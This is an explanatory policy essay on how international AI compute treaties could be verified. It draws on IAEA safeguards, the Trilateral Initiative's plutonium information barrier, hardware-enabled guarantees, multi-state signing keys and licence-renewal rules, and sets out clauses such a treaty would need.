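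Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency may not operate a nuclear facility or direct its staff, and they must avoid hampering its work. Routine access normally covers only agreed "strategic points", and a country can reject individual inspectors. If the agency cannot verify that material is still in peaceful use, its board can report the country to the UN Security Council, but the agency cannot shut down a reactor. Safeguards, like tachographs and flight recorders, are therefore a precedent for reporting but not for licences that expire.

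Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines the IAEA's tools one at a time, which is sensible because some transfer to AI better than others. A seal does the same job on a server cabinet as on a storage cask. But nuclear material gives off radiation that border detectors can pick up, and Ansari points out that AI chips have no such signature.

### The problem of joint trust

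An inspector has to know that a device is authentic, meaning that it follows the agreed design and the host hasn't altered it. The host has to know that the device reveals nothing except the agreed answer. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, describes the ideal as showing one party that another is following the rules while both keep their most important secrets.

These needs conflict because each side wants to be the last to examine the device alone. If an inspectorate brings a sealed device to Malaysia, the authorities there will want to open it and look for a hidden transmitter. After they have had it to themselves for a week, the inspectorate can't be sure it is still the same device. If Malaysia supplies the device instead, the inspectorate has the same worry from the start.

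From 1996 to 2002, Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked in the Trilateral Initiative on a way to put plutonium from dismantled weapons under permanent IAEA monitoring while it was still in secret shapes, because converting it first could take decades. Shea (2001), who ran the IAEA's office for the project, writes in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that the three parties considered every available measurement method and concluded that each could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data.

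Their solution was to put fairly ordinary radiation detectors behind an "information barrier", a shielded enclosure that let out only a pass or a fail. The machine answered three questions:

1. Does the container hold plutonium?
2. Is there less than a tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239, as in weapons-grade material?
3. Is the mass of plutonium above an agreed threshold?

*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes a design that protected both sides. To protect the host, the computers had no hard drives and kept secret measurements only in memory that is erased when the power is cut. A "security watchdog" cut the power if anyone opened the machine during a secret measurement. The machine also had an open mode for the inspector's benefit, which displayed the raw data from unclassified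 samples.

The detectors and their computers received no signal indicating which mode was on, so they should have behaved the same way in both. This matters because a device that can recognise a test can be programmed to pass it and cheat afterwards, as Volkswagen's diesel cars were. An AI counter would need the same protection, so nothing about an inspector's test calculation should reveal that it is a test.

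Secrecy also made the machine harder to repair. Two American prototypes developed intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when the builders had no diagnostic information. Langner and colleagues suggested giving the host a private display of error codes. The connection would be one-way, to assure inspectors that the host wasn't using the display to tamper with the machine.

The parties found it harder to agree on who should build the machine. Under the plan that Shea described in 2001, the host country would manufacture it and certify that it could not be used to spy. The IAEA would then authenticate it, which Shea called the agency's "most challenging" task. *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021) explains that if the IAEA supplied the equipment instead, the host would examine it by undisclosed methods, and might reject it without giving a reason or never return it. The working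 group agreed that all three parties should design, build and test the equipment together.

They never got to use the machine. By November 2001 the two governments were close to approving a model agreement, but the Bush and Putin administrations were less interested than their predecessors, and the project ended in 2002 (Shea, in *The Trilateral Initiative*). American and Russian laboratories kept developing the machine and demonstrated a prototype in 2009, though Mayhew notes that the IAEA would still have had to authenticate it.

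The project is good evidence that rivals can design a yes-or-no device together, but it doesn't show how reliable such a device would be over years of use. The plutonium machine's task was also simpler than an AI device's would be. Its software was stored in memory that nobody could rewrite, and it ran the same three checks on an object that did not change. The guarantee processor is attractive largely because states can change its rules, but both sides would have to check it again after every change.

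### What have researchers proposed for AI?

Researchers have written many treaty proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight that go into detail on verification or enforcement, and finds up to a hundred policies in a single source. The proposals differ most in how much they would forbid.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would allow large training runs under supervision. Above a computation threshold, developers would have to accept audits of their models, information security and management. A network of government AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

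The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has gone much further. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require members to move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored facilities, with international checks that every member had complied. MIRI expects this to be straightforward for large data centres because intelligence agencies probably already know where they are.

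Two broader studies cover what states could verify. Scher (2024), also writing for MIRI, surveys possible methods for three example policy goals in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, deliberately make pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, and still find that states could verify many agreements without speculative technical advances.

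Aarne and Petrie (2025) give the most detailed plan for the devices themselves in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*. They suggest three ways to get a guarantee processor that rivals would trust: review an existing design together, create a new one together, or use two processors in each device. With two processors, each of two rival blocs would make one, and the device would lock down if the processors' outputs didn't match. Neither bloc could then falsify a report alone, but either could stop the chips by building its processor to produce mismatched outputs.

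The factories would need monitoring too. Aarne and Petrie propose cameras, resident observers from each bloc, and detailed testing of perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If someone had altered 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. With 100 altered devices, the chance would fall below 10%. Sampling is therefore better at preventing large-scale secret training than model theft, which may require only one compromised device.

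These demands have grown since the idea first appeared. In August 2024, the memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* expressed the hope that checks on the chip itself would remove the need for chip registries, location tracking and human inspections. Eight months later, Aarne and Petrie expected a treaty to need registries and inspections, at least at first, and thought location checks would help.

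Aarne and Petrie distinguish two kinds of treaty. In a verification-based treaty, the devices report and governments respond to violations by other means, such as sanctions or abandoning the limits. In a ruleset-based treaty, the chips block forbidden work. They think a verification-based treaty would probably be more stable, because if one country cheats, the others can immediately stop complying too. Under a ruleset-based treaty, a country that had secretly found a way to bypass the rules could race ahead while other countries' chips still enforced them.

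Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to examine whether countries would keep to either kind. In it, two blocs compare staying in the treaty with racing for dominance. Suppose winning the race is worth 1.5 times as much as the present balance of power, losing is worth nothing, and breaking the treaty first gives a 75% chance of winning. Breaking it first then has an expected value of 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125, compared with 1 for staying in. A chance of about 11% that the race ends in a catastrophe worth nothing to either side cancels this advantage, which is close to the 10% they give. But the result depends heavily on the value of winning. If winning is worth three times the present balance, the risk of catastrophe has to be about 56% to cancel the advantage.

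*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause during which computing power keeps growing. As it grows, a secret project can catch up with the frozen frontier more quickly, which leaves the other side less time to respond. In one worked example, cooperation is sustainable for 18.9 months. That figure depends on the assumptions, but the reasoning suggests that a treaty should also limit the growth of computing power or tighten its monitoring every year.

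### Who could stop the chips if five states shared the keys?

Suppose the United States, China, France, Malaysia and Brazil each hold a signing key, and the chips accept any instruction that three of them have signed. Ten different groups of three could then authorise an instruction. No state could do so alone, and a thief would have to steal three keys.

Blocking an instruction also takes three states, because if only two refuse, the other three can still sign. In general, if an instruction needs *k* signatures out of *n*, then *n* − *k* + 1 states must refuse in order to block it. (Aarne and Petrie give *n* − *k*, which is one too few.)

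A permanent minority therefore has no protection. If the United States, France and Brazil always voted together, they could approve a rule that slowed every chip in Malaysia, and China and Malaysia could not prevent it. Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to insist on a veto for this reason. Weighted votes could provide one. If the United States and China had three votes each, the other three states had one each, and every instruction needed seven of the nine votes, either big power could block an instruction alone, and the three smaller states could block one together.

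This analysis changes if a state's failure to sign has consequences. If each state again has one vote, a stop-order rule lets the chips run unless three states sign an order to stop them. A renewal rule, which is how an expiring licence works, stops the chips unless three states sign a new licence.

| Want the chips to run | Want them to stop | Silent | Stop-order rule | Renewal rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
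| 3 | 2 | 0 | Run | Run |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | Stop | Stop |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | Run | Stop |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Run | Stop |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | Run | Stop |

The rules give the same result when every state votes. When some states don't vote, the renewal rule can stop the chips even if hardly any states want that, or none do, as in the last row.

Renewals would occasionally fail by accident. If each of the five states independently missed 5% of its deadlines because of holidays, elections or broken equipment, the chance that three or more would miss the same renewal and cause a lapse would be about 0.12%. Over ten years of monthly renewals, the chance of at least one lapse would be 13%. If one hostile state always refused to sign, the chance of a lapse would rise to 1.4% a month, or about 16% a year. If all five states had to sign, 23% of renewals would fail even with no hostile states. A grace period would prevent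 most accidental lapses, but not a deliberate refusal.

Combining vetoes with the renewal rule would be especially dangerous, since either big power could let every chip in the system lapse. Aarne and Petrie propose making rules hard to change but easy to continue. All the key-holding states would have to sign new rules, which might last three months. If they couldn't agree on a replacement, a majority, or even a single state, could extend the old ones.

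If extensions are easy, a state could publicly sign stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for use in a hidden data centre. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each state's key in a device that numbers everything it signs, so that it cannot produce two conflicting signatures, but they leave the details to further research. The number of signatures needed for an extension also determines whom a licence can restrain, since a licence that Malaysia could extend alone would not restrain Malaysia.

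### The mechanisms treaties need most are the least ready

Ansari's central finding is that the mechanisms treaties need are not yet available. On-chip counters, guarantee processors, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and hardware off-switches all suit a treaty well but still require research. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that widespread deployment would take another 4 years.

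Together that makes five and a half to eight years, so if serious work began in January 2027, the devices would be common enough between mid-2032 and early 2035. Ansari thinks the small group of countries that now dominates advanced chipmaking could lose that position by about 2032 on a pessimistic view, or 2036 on an optimistic one, which would make it much harder to get a device into every new chip. On the pessimistic view, even the fastest programme would finish slightly too late.

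Ansari also rates physical inspections, electricity metering and chip registries as well suited to treaties, and the first two are at least partly usable now. A treaty could therefore begin with inspectors, seals and lists of serial numbers, and add electronic devices as they pass joint tests.

Ansari recommends starting with domestic rules, then adding bilateral deals and finally a multilateral treaty, and says nuclear governance also developed from bilateral agreements. But the NPT, a multilateral treaty, opened for signature in 1968, four years before the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaty limiting missiles. A broad treaty with modest duties may sometimes be easier to agree on than a narrow one between the main rivals.

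### Would countries accept such a device?

Many countries would see hardware-enforced oversight as a threat to their sovereignty, because hardware that outsiders can disable gives chip-producing states, above all the United States, leverage over everyone who buys from them. Ansari argues that better engineering cannot remove this objection.

The best reply to this objection is to leave out the power to stop anything. In Aarne and Petrie's verification-based treaty, the chip's user always knows what it is reporting and can refuse to report. This answers most of the objection, although the user isn't entirely free to refuse if the country would lose its next shipment of chips as a result.

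Sharing the keys is a weaker reply, because it protects only the states that hold a key or can form a blocking group. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share a key as a bloc. They also keep the earlier idea of permanently approved basic rules, which they compare to a bill of rights. Under these rules, small clusters could run any computation and previously approved work could continue, whatever the key-holding states decided. A Malaysian hospital's diagnostic system might then keep running through a diplomatic crisis. But they concede that such rules would be very hard to build into early versions.

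Supporters can also point out that the United States already sets chip export rules alone. A treaty would give Malaysia some say in them. That should appeal to countries that depend on American chips, but much less to China, which makes its own.

Equal treatment would probably persuade more governments than any of these arguments. The NPT allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons, and those five choose which of their facilities the IAEA may inspect. In 1993 the United States offered ten tonnes of highly enriched uranium and two tonnes of plutonium for inspection, but it could have withdrawn all of it at will. This unequal treatment has caused resentment, and a chip treaty that let Washington and Beijing choose which data centres to open to inspectors would do the same.

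### The clauses a treaty would need

The host state would give its permission in the treaty's consent clause, since an operator cannot give it on the state's behalf. The clause should list reading a device, updating its firmware and stopping a chip separately, because a state may allow devices to be read but not chips to be stopped. An annex for each data centre could specify the devices and the data they send, as the IAEA's subsidiary arrangements do for nuclear sites.

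A treaty would have to settle how much notice inspectors must give and whether military sites are exempt. The IAEA's model agreement provides for 24 hours' notice of routine inspections at the most sensitive facilities and a week's notice elsewhere, and allows some inspections with no notice. A week would be too long for a data centre, because an operator with missing chips could borrow replacements from another site. The agreement also lets countries take nuclear material out of safeguards for permitted military uses, such as submarine reactors. A similar exemption for military data centres could make a chip treaty almost useless, because the same chips can train civilian and military models.

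The IAEA's "exclusive purpose" is a good starting point for rules on data use. Malaysia would want to know whether BIS could use a treaty report to refuse an export licence, and the operator would want to know whether the chip designer could see the report. If either is allowed, operators will have a reason to keep the device's reports as uninformative as possible. The treaty should also specify how long the inspectorate may keep the reports.

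A clause on false alarms needs a threshold and a procedure. The Trilateral Initiative based its sample sizes on the assumption that losing about 1% of the monitored material could matter strategically. For a million AI chips, 1% is 10,000, enough to reach the EU's training threshold in less than twelve days, so a chip treaty would need a much smaller figure. If too many chips failed to respond, the treaty could give the operator a few days to explain, then require an inspection and a decision by the members. If the treaty included licences, the members could refuse to renew them for the missing chips and leave the rest of the site running.

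Withdrawal terms are harder to settle. The NPT requires three months' notice. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the 1991 START treaty on nuclear missiles required six months' notice and let a country leave only if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. A large cluster can train a model in weeks, far less than six months, so the devices should keep reporting throughout the notice period.

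The treaty also has to say what happens to the hardware when a country withdraws. If the chips stop working, the country isn't really free to leave, but if they unlock, it leaves with a large stock of unrestricted chips. Someone would also have to cancel the departing state's signing key, which may be difficult if manufacturers have built the list of accepted keys into every chip.

A country can damage the record without leaving the treaty. In 2021 Iran let IAEA cameras keep running but withheld the recordings, and in 2022 it removed many of the cameras. A Georgia Tech article on inspection equipment, which covers North Korea's 2009 expulsion of inspectors, explains that breaking seals or removing cameras ends the "continuity of the knowledge" about a site. Inspectors who return later cannot reconstruct what happened in between. The treaty could require members to treat an unexplained gap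 in the reports as seriously as a bad reading.

A treaty doesn't bind countries that haven't joined it, so members would have to use trade to get them to accept oversight. The NPT forbids its members to supply nuclear material to countries without nuclear weapons unless the material is under safeguards. A chip treaty could similarly allow exports only to data centres that accept the device. This would work as long as members made nearly all the advanced chips, but it would give other countries a reason to make their own.

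Taiwan needs a special arrangement, because it makes most of the world's advanced chips and many governments would refuse to sign a treaty with it as a state. The IAEA does not recognise Taiwan as a state, but it inspects nuclear facilities there under a 1971 agreement that also includes the United States. Chip inspectors could enter Taiwanese factories on similar terms if Beijing tolerated it.
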